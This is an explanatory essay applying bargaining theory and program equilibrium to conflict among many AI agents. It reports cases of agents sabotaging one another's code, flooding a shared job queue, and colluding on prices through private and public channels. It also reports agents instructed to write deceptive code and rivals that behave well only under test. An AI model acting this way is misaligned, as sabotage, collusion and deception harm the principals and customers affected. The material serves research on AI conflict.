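# Bargaining Failure and Conflict Among Many Competing AI Agents

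## Bargaining, conflict and deployments of many AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work on a task over many steps. It reads files, runs commands, sends messages and acts on the results, with little or no human direction. When several agents need the same scarce thing, such as computing time, a shared server or customers in a market, they can agree on how to divide it, or each can try to grab what it needs. Researchers who study bargaining among AI agents want to know which of these will happen, and why agents might fight when a settlement would be better for all of them.

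*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes a small case. Researchers asked agents to manage job queues on a system with finite bandwidth and, in some runs, gave them no other means to coordinate. The agents wrote polling daemons, background programs that checked 30 times a second whether a job could go through. In one run the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117 jobs. Taking turns would presumably have got more work done for everybody, but no single agent could achieve this by polling less often, since the others' requests would have filled the gap.

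### Instances, copies and principals

"The AI" can mean a trained model, one running program or many of them, and disputes between agents are hard to describe without distinguishing these meanings. A model's weights are the numerical parameters it learned in training. An instance is one running process of a model, with its own task and its own context (the instructions, messages and results it has to work from). Copies are instances that run on the same weights, even if their tasks differ. An assistant that books flights for a family and another that sets fares for the airline are copies if both run on the same Claude model.

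Software is easy to copy, so a developer can spread the vast cost of training one system over millions of instances, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation survey.

Instances that share weights also tend to reason alike. According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their context, underlying model and scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools). When these are the same, much of the agents' behaviour is too. In one experiment, 30 agents on the same model came online together to build a game, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate working version of the code) with the same name.

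The principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. Copies can have different principals, who can want incompatible things. Incompatible tasks can cause conflict even without such differences. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three instances of one Claude model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and they sabotaged one another's work. Saying that an agent "wants" an outcome means that the agent works towards it, and does not imply that the agent has an inner life.

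In a multipolar deployment, many AI agents act without any single agent or owner in charge. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges uses the related phrase "multipolar scenarios" for a future with several AI systems powerful enough to transform the world. Shared codebases and online markets can already have the same structure, with much lower stakes.

Even a single company can run a large number of agents side by side. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which Soni covered for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents worked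 six hours for every hour that an employee worked that month.

Those figures are counts of agents on a platform with one owner. Anthropic screens every action on the platform before it goes ahead, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion agent decisions that month, as Soni reported. Agents that represent rival firms in an open market have no common owner to screen their actions.

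### Why a fight is a puzzle

Political scientists developed much of the relevant theory to explain wars between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) started by observing that wars are destructive yet keep happening. Sometimes this is because people are irrational, and sometimes because the leaders who order a war leave others to suffer its effects. Fearon wanted to explain the harder case, in which both sides are rational, take the damage into account and still fight.

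Both sides lose something in a fight, whoever wins, so they have a reason to look for a deal that avoids those losses. Fearon argued that to explain why they fought, we need to know what stopped them from making one. In his view, the common answer that each side must expect to gain more than it loses leaves this unexplained.

The arithmetic is easy to see with computing time in place of territory. Agents A and B dispute 100 units of computing. They could fight over it, say by killing each other's processes or locking each other out of the server. A would win the whole pool with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the fight would cost each of them the equivalent of 10 units, win or lose. On average, conflict is then worth:

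- to A: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50
- to B: 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30

Now suppose that they divide the pool, with *x* units going to A and 100 − *x* to B. A does better than by fighting if *x* is above 50. B does better if 100 − *x* is above 30, which means that *x* is below 70. So every division that gives A between 50 and 70 units beats fighting for both of them. This set of divisions is the settlement range. (Fearon calls it the bargaining range and writes it as running from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's chance of winning and the two *c*'s are the costs of fighting, all as fractions of the prize.)

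The range is 20 units wide, which is the sum of the two sides' costs. A's chance of winning moves the range up or down but doesn't change its width. If A would win with probability 0.9, the range would run from 80 to 100. B would still do better to settle but could get at most 20 units, so a settlement in this model need not be fair. If A's chance is 0.6 again but a fight costs each side 25, the range widens to run from 35 to 85. A more destructive fight therefore leaves more room for a deal, but it also gives the two sides more to haggle over.

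This argument concerns what the agents can expect before they fight. If A fights and wins, it ends up with 90, more than any division in the range would have given it, so A may not regret fighting. But the two agents together have still lost 20 units, and they could have given everything to A without fighting. In Fearon's account, this waste is what makes room for an agreement beforehand.

The result rests on three assumptions, none of which Fearon thought especially strong for states:

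- There is one true probability that A would win, and both sides know that there is, even if their own estimates differ.
- Neither side likes to gamble, so each would take half the prize for certain over a coin toss for all of it, or at worst would be indifferent.
- The thing in dispute divides finely enough for some division to fall inside the range.

Computing time meets the last condition, divisibility, about as well as anything could, but an agent's task may not. Suppose that A's job needs all 100 units and is worthless with 99. Then no division of the pool is of any use to A. Fearon's remedies for indivisible prizes include side payments, taking turns and drawing lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. A lottery works here too, provided that the loser honours the draw. If A has between a 50 and 70 per cent chance of winning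 the whole pool, and B gets it otherwise, both sides again do better than by fighting.

A bargaining failure is an outcome that every party likes less than some agreement they could have reached. Conflict means that the parties spend resources to damage, block or coerce one another instead of agreeing. A fight over the 100 units is both, but bargaining can also fail without conflict, as when A and B argue until their slot on the server expires. Fearon's main explanations for why rational parties fail to settle within the range are hidden information about strength or resolve and promises that nobody can enforce.

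### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a standard model of the problem with promises. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. The table lists A's points first, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Two players who both reason like this end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. Over many rounds, steady cooperation also beats taking turns exploiting each other, which would give each player an average of 2.5 points per round.

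In the 100-unit dispute, the agents must pick one division out of many, and A wants 70 while B wants to give A 50. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, what to agree on is obvious, but each player gains by breaking the agreement. An outside enforcer would solve this by fining each defection 3 points. The fine cuts the payoff for defecting from 5 to 2 if the other player cooperates and from 1 to −2 if the other player defects, so cooperating becomes the better choice in both cases. The job queue was roughly a Prisoner's Dilemma, with modest polling as cooperation and flooding as defection, although nobody measured the agents' payoffs and there was no enforcer to fine them.

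### Conflict, miscoordination and collusion

Agents can also interfere with each other when they have no dispute. Hammond and colleagues classify multi-agent failures by whether the agents have the same goal and whether cooperation between them is desirable.

Miscoordination is a failure to act together among agents that share a goal. To demonstrate it, researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on different driving conventions. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other learned to pull over to the left, as in India. In simulated road scenes, these models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. They failed because they had learned incompatible conventions, not because either had anything to gain from blocking an emergency vehicle.

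Hammond and colleagues use the word "conflict" broadly when agents' goals only partly overlap. It covers any outcome short of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, so it includes both wars and exhausted fisheries. They acknowledge that other writers use the word more narrowly. The narrower sense is more useful for disputes between agents because it distinguishes waste from attack. For example, overfishing a lake is a bargaining failure if the fishers could have agreed on quotas, but it becomes a conflict in the narrower sense only when somebody starts cutting nets.

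The job queue is hard to classify under either definition. The agents had separate jobs to complete, so it counts as conflict in the broad sense. But they flooded the system to get their own requests accepted, and Anthropic does not describe any attempt to harm the other agents. It is also unclear whether they turned down an agreement, since they had no channel for making one. Anthropic suggests a shared forum as a possible remedy, but says it would depend on how people prompt the agents and how inclined the underlying model is to collaborate.

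Collusion is cooperation at the expense of someone outside the group. Anthropic also ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents bought at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. The agents bargained successfully, but customers would have paid higher prices as a result. A lack of conflict among agents is therefore not enough to show that a deployment is going well for people.

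In the definition of miscoordination, agents have the same goal if they rank outcomes identically, as two teammates do if they win or lose a prize together. Two agents that each want the prize for themselves have symmetric but opposed goals. Two copies also have opposed goals if each is told to secure all 100 units for its own principal, even though their weights are identical and their instructions differ only in the principal's name.

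Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and modelling one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the tension lies in the goals themselves and more capable agents may produce worse results.

### Three views of what capable agents will do

The examples so far mostly involve wasted computing time. Torges argues that bargaining failure between far more powerful systems could end in human extinction or something worse. An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any that has occurred so far. A war between powerful AI systems, or a threat that one of them carries out, could in principle cause such suffering.

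How likely any of this is depends on what capable agents do when their aims collide, and opinion divides roughly into three views:

- Capable agents will settle their disputes, because a fight burns resources that they could have shared and better reasoners are better at finding a deal and making it stick.
- Capable agents can still fight, even when each of them faithfully serves its principal, because intelligence alone does not reveal a rival's hidden strength, make promises binding or pick one division out of many.
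- Copies of one model are not rivals, because they have the same underlying goals, or at least reason so much alike that each can expect the other to choose as it does.

People who expect AI agents to reach settlements and people who expect some fights disagree mainly about how far greater capability helps agents avoid conflict. Torges holds that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev would have had no guarantee of getting through the Cuban missile crisis, since skill at bargaining does not settle which of several reasonable agreements to adopt. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask what must be true for such work to be effective (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). If every agent able to wage a costly fight were also able to avoid one, the work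 would make little practical difference.

There is also disagreement about whether alignment, meaning that an agent does what its principal intends, would reduce conflict. It might prevent fights that no human would endorse. But Hammond and colleagues note that agents aligned with different people can still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge. An agent that serves one side faithfully may also extend that side's dispute to settings its principal is not watching.

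Copies of a model share weights but may have separate tasks, and it is unclear which matters more for whether they cooperate. If two copies are bound to make the same choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither can get the 5 or 0 that results when only one defects. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, which favours cooperation. Some decision theorists accept that reasoning and others reject it. Even if it is sound, two agents that think alike could just as well both defect. Bargaining models written for states also assume a fixed number of parties, but an agent that can copy itself may be able to enlarge its side of a dispute within minutes, and two agents that can merge into one successor may have nothing left to fight over.

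## The view that capable agents will settle their disputes

The case for settlement starts from the fact that fighting is wasteful, which gives capable agents a reason to look for a deal. People often find one, and Goldstein notes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that "most conflicts do not end in war". He still argues that war between AI systems and humanity is relatively likely, but some of his reasons depend on how much the two sides differ. AI systems and people may analyse information in different ways, and AI systems may have no cities or civilians that both sides could agree to spare. Two AI agents built along similar lines might have fewer of these problems with each other.

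Fearon's main explanations for war were hidden information and promises that nobody can enforce. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton gives one reason for optimism: advanced AI systems may be much better than people at revealing what they know and committing to keep their promises. A program can, at least in principle, share its source code, while people have no comparable way to reveal their intentions.

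### Conditional commitment

No one-sided commitment leads the players to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes. If A binds itself to cooperate whatever B does, B still does better by defecting. A needs to promise to cooperate only if B does, and to be able to check that B has made a matching promise.

Program equilibrium, which Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, makes such promises precise. Each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could score higher by changing only their own program.

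The simplest cooperative program compares the two source codes, cooperates if they are identical and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3 points. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1 point. Cooperation is therefore stable in a single round, without an outside enforcer.

But this arrangement breaks easily. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that an extra space in one player's code would make both programs defect. Two designers working separately would be unlikely to write identical code. It would be better for each program to respond to the other's behavior, regardless of how the other is written.

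An obvious way to do this is to run the other program and copy its move. Unfortunately, if both players submit such a program, A's runs B's, which runs A's, and so on without end. Oesterheld's solution, in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), is to cooperate outright with some small probability, written ε, and otherwise to copy what the other program does against this one. If ε is 0.05 and both players submit this program, A's works as follows:

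1. It draws a random number. With a 5 per cent chance, it cooperates immediately and stops.
2. Otherwise, it runs a simulation of B's program playing against A's.
3. The simulated program makes its own random draw. It either cooperates immediately or runs a further simulation, this time of A's program.
4. Eventually one of these nested programs cooperates outright. The program that was simulating it copies that move, the next one up copies that, and the cooperation passes all the way back to the start.

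The chain takes (1 − ε)/ε = 19 simulations on average and ends in cooperation regardless of its length. B's program goes through the same steps, so both players get 3 points.

If B submits a program that always defects, A's program cooperates in 5 per cent of cases and otherwise copies the defection, so B scores 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average. A program that defects half the time scores about 2.3, which is still less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. With these payoffs, B can't improve on cooperating as long as ε is no more than one third.

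Filan raised two complaints about this program. It is slow when ε is small, because it needlessly repeats the same exchange many times. It also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, when it could defect and take the 5 points. Oesterheld replied that software could often detect the repetition and skip it. He was less sure that the second complaint was a real fault, since someone may make a program look easy to exploit as part of a strategy.

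Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate. When two such programs meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, but they can still both cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If a proof of P exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. It follows from the theorem that a proof does exist, and the programs find it if they can search through long enough proofs. Oesterheld (2022) explains in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that proof-based programs can also cooperate with programs that simulate their opponents, so the two designers need not have chosen the same method.

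Kalai and co-authors proved a much more general theorem in 2010, which Clifton summarises. It applies to agents that know all the relevant facts, can make commitments that depend on one another's, and can act on a shared random draw, such as a coin toss they all see. Any Pareto-efficient outcome that gives each agent more than it could guarantee itself alone is then an equilibrium under some set of commitments.

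If fighting is the worst thing either agent can do to the other in the dispute over computing, the theorem covers every division that gives A between 50 and 70 units. It also covers the lottery for a job that needs all 100 units, because both agents have bound themselves to accept the result.

Shared randomness matters more when there are more than two agents. A program that simulates two opponents, each of which simulates two more, can start new simulations faster than the old ones finish. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solved this by giving all the programs the same random sequence, which determines how deep the simulations go. They also proved that without shared randomness, simulation-based programs can't achieve everything that other programs can.

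### Disclosure

The theorem of Kalai and co-authors assumes that the agents know the facts. If B knows its own strength and A does not, A may offer too little and end up in a fight. In some situations, though, A can infer B's strength from B's silence.

Suppose B's chance of winning a fight is 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and that A thinks these equally likely. B can prove its strength but can't fake the evidence. If B always stayed silent, A would assume the average, 40 per cent. A B with a 60 per cent chance would therefore get a better offer by showing its evidence. Once A expects this, it takes silence to mean 20 or 40 per cent, which average 30, so a B with a 40 per cent chance also gains by showing its evidence. Only a B with a 20 per cent chance then stays silent, so A can infer its strength from its silence. Grossman and Milgrom each published versions of this argument in 1981, and economists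 call the process unravelling.

Unravelling stops if B may be unable to prove its strength, because A can no longer tell whether a silent B is weak or just has no evidence. Clifton adds that proof may take too much computation, or may expose more than B's strength. If B's advantage comes from a secret technology, for example, A might learn from the evidence how to counter it. B would like to reveal only its odds of winning, but that may be hard to do without also revealing the technology.

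B also has reason to stay silent if A would use the information to drive a harder bargain. In the original dispute, fighting is worth 30 units to B. If A learns this and can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can offer B barely more than 30 and keep nearly 70 for itself. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses situations like this, in which a party prefers to keep the other side uninformed. Being able to show evidence can leave that party worse off in some equilibria than having none.

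Agents can avoid these problems if they agree, before anyone reveals the information, on how it will be used. In one of Clifton's examples, one side discloses its military strength and a secret technology. In return, the other side commits not to use the secret harmfully and to settle the dispute by a lottery, with the odds set by the first side's chance of winning a war.

In the computing dispute, B reveals that it would win 40 per cent of the time, and the agents hold a lottery that gives B a 40 per cent chance of the whole pool. B can then expect 40 units instead of the 30 from fighting, and A can expect 60 instead of 50. DiGiovanni and Clifton showed in 2022 that agents able to disclose and commit conditionally always have an efficient equilibrium available. Clifton concludes that if such agents still keep their information to themselves, it must be because conditional disclosure is not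 feasible for them. Copies of the agents might make it feasible by inspecting one another and reporting back only what the deal requires.

### Repeated dealing, reputation and enforcement

Agents that can't read each other's code can still use methods that work between people. The best known is to deal with the same partner repeatedly. Suppose B plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying A's previous move. If A defects once and then goes back to cooperating, it gets 5 points and then 0, instead of the 3 points per round it would get from steady cooperation. A gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, if there is one. With these payoffs, A comes out ahead on average by defecting once only if the chance of another round is below two thirds.

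The limit on ε comes from the same number. Oesterheld built his program by adapting tit for tat to a single encounter, with each simulation standing in for an earlier round. The chain of simulations continues with probability 1 − ε, which is at least two thirds when ε is at most one third.

Reputation extends this to partners who have never met. If B can look up how A treated others, A has something to lose even in a one-off deal. But the record must be attached to something that lasts. An instance that exists for one task has no later dealings to protect, and if it can start again under a new name, a bad record does it little harm. The principal or the developer does have later dealings, so a record kept in their name would be a better deterrent. It would also be a less precise one, since a principal may change models and a developer's model serves many principals with different aims.

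Outside enforcement, such as the fine for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, doesn't require repetition or readable code. States have no higher authority to impose such a fine, which is why Fearon took unenforceable promises so seriously. Many AI agents today are subject to a higher authority, because they work on platforms whose owners can block them and for principals who answer to courts. Outside enforcement may be the most practical of the routes for now. But the enforcer must notice the breach and be stronger than the agents it polices, so this route would help least with the very powerful systems that worry Torges.

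### Whether agents would choose the peaceful equilibrium

The theorems on commitment and disclosure show that a good equilibrium exists, but not that agents will reach it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when every program can read the others, because a program that always defects gives its opponent no reason to cooperate.

Programs that read each other can also go wrong in less obvious ways. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect sounds friendly, but it defects against a copy of itself. Two copies of a more suspicious-sounding program, which defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, do cooperate. Both results again follow from Löb's theorem. The friendly programs can prove that they will both defect, because a proof of this would make them both defect.

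*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) includes both programs in a set of eight matched against one another in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper reports three groups of equilibria. In one, the players always cooperate, and in another they always defect. The third lies between these two, and in it both players cooperate 11 times in 18.

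They then simulated populations in which programs became more common if they scored above average. Every population with these eight programs settled on full cooperation, as did 97.5 per cent of populations with a larger set of ten. This is good evidence for the optimists, because it concerns which equilibrium the programs reach and not only which ones exist. But selection removed the programs that did badly over many rounds, which would not happen in a single high-stakes dispute between two strangers.

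The populations also had only one cooperative outcome to find. Real bargaining offers many, and the agents may disagree about which to choose. Even the Prisoner's Dilemma has an equilibrium where A cooperates 60 per cent of the time and B always cooperates. A then averages 3.8 points and B averages 1.8. B accepts this because A's program always defects against any other program B could submit, which would leave B with 1. Oesterheld told Filan that "almost everything can happen" in equilibrium. Two agents that each commit to their preferred outcome may therefore make incompatible commitments.

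### Whether agents can read each other

The discussion of programs so far assumes that each receives the other's exact code. An agent built on a language model usually reveals much less about itself to a rival. The rival may be able to send it questions but not see its weights, or may know only which company made it.

Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory to cover partial information of this kind. If an agent can always change what it does without changing what its opponent sees, the pure equilibria give the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a rival with sample questions runs into this problem because the rival can behave well on the test questions and differently on everything else. The tests deter it only if it can't tell them apart from the real dispute.

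Greater transparency helped in their experiments, but its effect was abrupt. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes, and they varied how confident a program had to be before it cooperated. With one type of signal and a required confidence of 80 per cent, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. When programs had to be certain, only complete transparency was enough for cooperation. These results come from eight toy programs and are weak evidence of where a threshold for real agents would lie, but they suggest that a modest gain in transparency could achieve nothing.

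Programs that rely on proof have particular trouble with neural networks because, as Cooper and colleagues note, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large network. Simulation avoids this problem, since A's program only has to run B's and observe what it does. But B would have to hand over its weights and instructions, which its developer and principal may want to keep secret. A would also need assurance that B will actually use the system it handed over.

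Language models might avoid some of these problems by reading code as a human programmer does, without formal proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of one another's policies, as a practical substitute for exact program equilibrium.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models read strategic code by asking them whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. That is impressive for reading alone, and newer models would probably do better. But an agent that misjudges one rival in eight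 has a weak basis for a binding commitment when the stakes are high. Models also did worse on programs that use randomness, as Oesterheld's does.

The researchers then had agents running on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs that played against each other. Over ten rounds, each agent could read its opponent's previous program and revise its own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did write misleading code, but they did not do much better than their opponents.

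In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents' programs read their opponents' code mostly in the first round of rewriting. After that, they mostly used simple rules like tit for tat, which responded to the opponent's earlier moves. So the cooperation seems to have come more from repeated play than from transparency. It was also fragile. When the researchers used the scores to model a changing population, either honest or deceptive agents could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers always took over.

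The agents in these experiments read short Python programs that the agents had written to play for them, rather than each other's weights. This suggests a way around the problem of opaque networks: two agents could leave a disputed decision to small programs that both can check, while keeping their own workings private. The arrangement would bind them only in the moves that the programs control. An agent that had accepted a division of the server's computing time could still try to lock the other out in some other way, unless the platform prevented it.

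More capable agents may eventually build successors that others can inspect fully. But Clifton warns that they could become able to start a destructive conflict well before then. In the meantime, AI agents might be little better than people at proving their strength or keeping their promises. Making a system transparent may also take time and effort that a rival spends on gaining an advantage.

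## The view that capable and aligned agents can still fight

Clifton and colleagues agree that agents with good enough tools for commitment and disclosure could avoid some kinds of conflict, but they argue that other kinds would remain.

Clifton treats a rational agent as one that maximises expected utility, meaning it picks the option with the best average result given its beliefs. Such agents can still end up with an outcome that all of them like less than some alternative. Clifton argues that this happens only because they hide relevant information, can't bind themselves to a peaceful deal, or fail to settle on the same deal. The first two reasons come from Fearon's account of war, which leaves out the third because Fearon assumed that states would find an efficient equilibrium if there was one. Clifton assumes only that each agent does the best it can given beliefs that may be wrong.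 Some agents may also find fighting attractive in itself.

Clifton argues informally that this list is complete, setting aside a few edge cases, such as an agent that refuses to cooperate because it expects others to punish cooperators. The list covers trivial waste as well as catastrophe, so it explains why a dispute might go wrong but not how bad the outcome would be.

The dispute over 100 units of computing can illustrate each cause. In the original version, A would win a fight with probability 0.6 and each side would use up 10 units by fighting, so both sides prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70 units to a fight.

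### Hidden costs and hidden strength

Suppose B's cost of fighting is either 10 or 30 units, and only B knows which. Fighting is worth 30 units to a low-cost B and 10 to a high-cost B. A makes a single demand, and they fight if B refuses. If accepting and fighting are worth the same to B, it accepts.

If A demands 70 units, B keeps 30 and accepts whatever its cost. If A demands 90, B keeps only 10. A high-cost B accepts this too, but a low-cost B fights, which leaves A with 50 on average. If *q* is the probability that B's cost is high, the demand for 90 is worth

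90*q* + 50(1 − *q*) = 50 + 40*q*

to A. This is more than 70 once *q* is above one half. At 0.6, the tougher demand is worth 74, so A makes it, and a fight follows 40 per cent of the time.

A has not made a mistake, because it gains 4 units on average compared with demanding 70. B loses 12 on average, of which 8 are wasted. Fearon proved that, under broad conditions, A's best demand carries some risk of war if A would lose little enough by fighting.

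Asking B about its costs would not help, because a high-cost B would claim to be low-cost to keep 30 units instead of 10. Fearon finds the same problem in the weeks before the First World War. Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but German leaders had already predicted that Russia would bluster, and they largely discounted the warning.

A warning is more believable if it comes with an action that a bluffer would be unwilling to take, such as mobilising troops. But many such actions work because they make war more likely. An agent might similarly kill a few of its rival's processes to show that it is willing to fight. In the example, a low-cost B has no reason to send such a signal, since it ends up with 30 units whether A believes it or not.

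Concern for reputation can also lead to conflict. Fearon notes that a small state may fight a war it expects to lose to deter others from attacking it. A developer's model that represents thousands of customers may likewise refuse a deal that is good for one of them to get better offers for the rest.

The two sides may also disagree about who would win. Suppose 100 units are at stake, A puts its chance of winning at 0.6, and B puts its own at 0.7. If each would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever wins, A wants at least 50 units and B wants at least 60, which adds up to more than 100. Russia and Japan had a similar disagreement before their war of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence but could not use it to bargain, because Russia would not have believed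 boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining Japan's plans would have made them easier to defeat.

Writers differ on whether more capable agents would disagree less. Fearon relies on an argument by the economist John Harsanyi that fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. If that is right, sharing information would be enough to end their disagreements. Torges is less confident because agents interpret evidence in light of their prior beliefs, which in a trained model could depend on the random numbers it started from or the opponents it met in training. One agent may therefore make a threat it considers credible while the other takes it for a bluff. Goldstein notes that AI capabilities are hard to measure and that a war between AI and humanity would involve new kinds of weapons. Both points could also apply to a war between AI systems.

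However, one of Fearon's observations favours the optimists. He knew of no clear case where leaders in a crisis took a rival's tough stance as evidence that the rival was stronger than they had thought. He therefore suggested that limits on people's reasoning may explain more disagreements about strength than secrets do. If so, better reasoners might avoid some of the wars that people have fought, but they would still make A's gamble on B's costs, because it involved no error of reasoning.

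### Promises that the stronger side would break

Now suppose neither agent has secrets. They can fight for control of the server today, but they cannot divide the computing time until next week. By then, B will have an upgrade that cuts A's chance of winning a fight from 0.6 to 0.3.

Fighting today is worth 50 units to A. Fighting next week would be worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to A and 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to B, so a settlement then would give A between 20 and 40. A attacks today because any such settlement is worth less to it than 50.

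B would like to prevent this, since a fight today is worth only 30 units to it. It could promise A 55 units next week and keep 45. But by then B could get 60 by fighting, so it would have no reason to keep the promise, and A knows this. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes the general pattern. To avoid a fight, the side that is weak now must promise its rival at least as much as the rival could get by force. If power shifts far and fast enough in its favor, the weak side will later want to break that promise.

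With these costs, the shift is large enough if A's chance of winning falls by more than 20 percentage points, which matches the two sides' combined costs. If it fell only to 0.45, the later settlement range would run from 35 to 55 units, and some of those deals would be good enough for A. A might still attack if it expected B to concede little. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept, even if it does not fear a later attack by its rival.

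Power might shift faster between AI systems than between states. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow with data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and faster still if systems can improve themselves. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's causes to states racing to build artificial superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as the more serious of the two.

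A related problem arises if the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, largely because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more. Computing time might also be a source of power for AI agents, because a unit that A concedes today could help B in their next dispute. But Fearon found that this problem causes war only if even the smallest possible concession greatly changes one side's chances of winning. Agents can hand over computing time in very small amounts, so they may often avoid the problem. That would be harder in a dispute over an administrator password, which can't be handed over in parts.

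An advantage from striking first can also make peace impossible to sustain. Suppose that A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did. Attacking first is then worth 65 units to A and 45 to B, and no division of 100 units gives both of them that much. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Tit for tat can't keep the peace between them, because whoever is shot first can't retaliate.

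Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages between states are often large enough to rule out a settlement. He thought they more plausibly narrow the range of possible settlements and make other problems harder to solve. But for software agents, a few seconds' head start in locking a rival out of a server might be decisive.

A side that is about to grow stronger can sometimes avoid a fight without making a promise. B could, for example, decline the upgrade or share it with A. Fearon points to a similar practice in European diplomacy, where states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. If B can't give up its advantage, it needs some way to bind itself. The optimists' answer works here if B can make a promise that it is unable to break, because any such promise of between 50 and 70 units leaves both sides better off than a fight.

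### Incompatible commitments

The ability to make binding promises also lets agents bind themselves to demands that can't all be met. For example, suppose agents A and B are in a dispute over 100 units. Each would win a fight with probability 0.5 and lose 20 units by fighting, whoever wins, so fighting is worth 30 units to each. Each agent commits to demanding either 60 or 40 units before it knows what the other has demanded. If the two demands leave anything over, the agents split it equally. The table lists A's units first.

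| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 40** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A demands 60** | 60, 40 | 30, 30 |

A does best to demand 60 if B demands 40, and to demand 40 if B demands 60, so it will demand 60 if it thinks the probability that B will demand 40 is above one half. Suppose that each agent puts this probability at 0.6. Each then expects 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 30 = 48 units from demanding 60, and 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 = 46 from demanding 40. Both demand 60 and end up with 30 each. They knew each other's strength and kept their commitments, but each was wrong about what the other would do.

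Accurate beliefs do not always prevent this. In one equilibrium of this game, each agent demands 60 half the time. Each correctly judges how likely the other is to yield, yet they still fight in a quarter of their encounters.

A shared standard of fairness would help, but Torges argues that reasonable standards can conflict. In the original dispute, an equal split would give A 50 units, while a split in proportion to strength would give it 60. If A insists on 60 and B insists on an equal split, they could go to war over 10 units. An agent may have a good reason to insist, since a rival could exploit an agent that accepted any offer slightly better than war.

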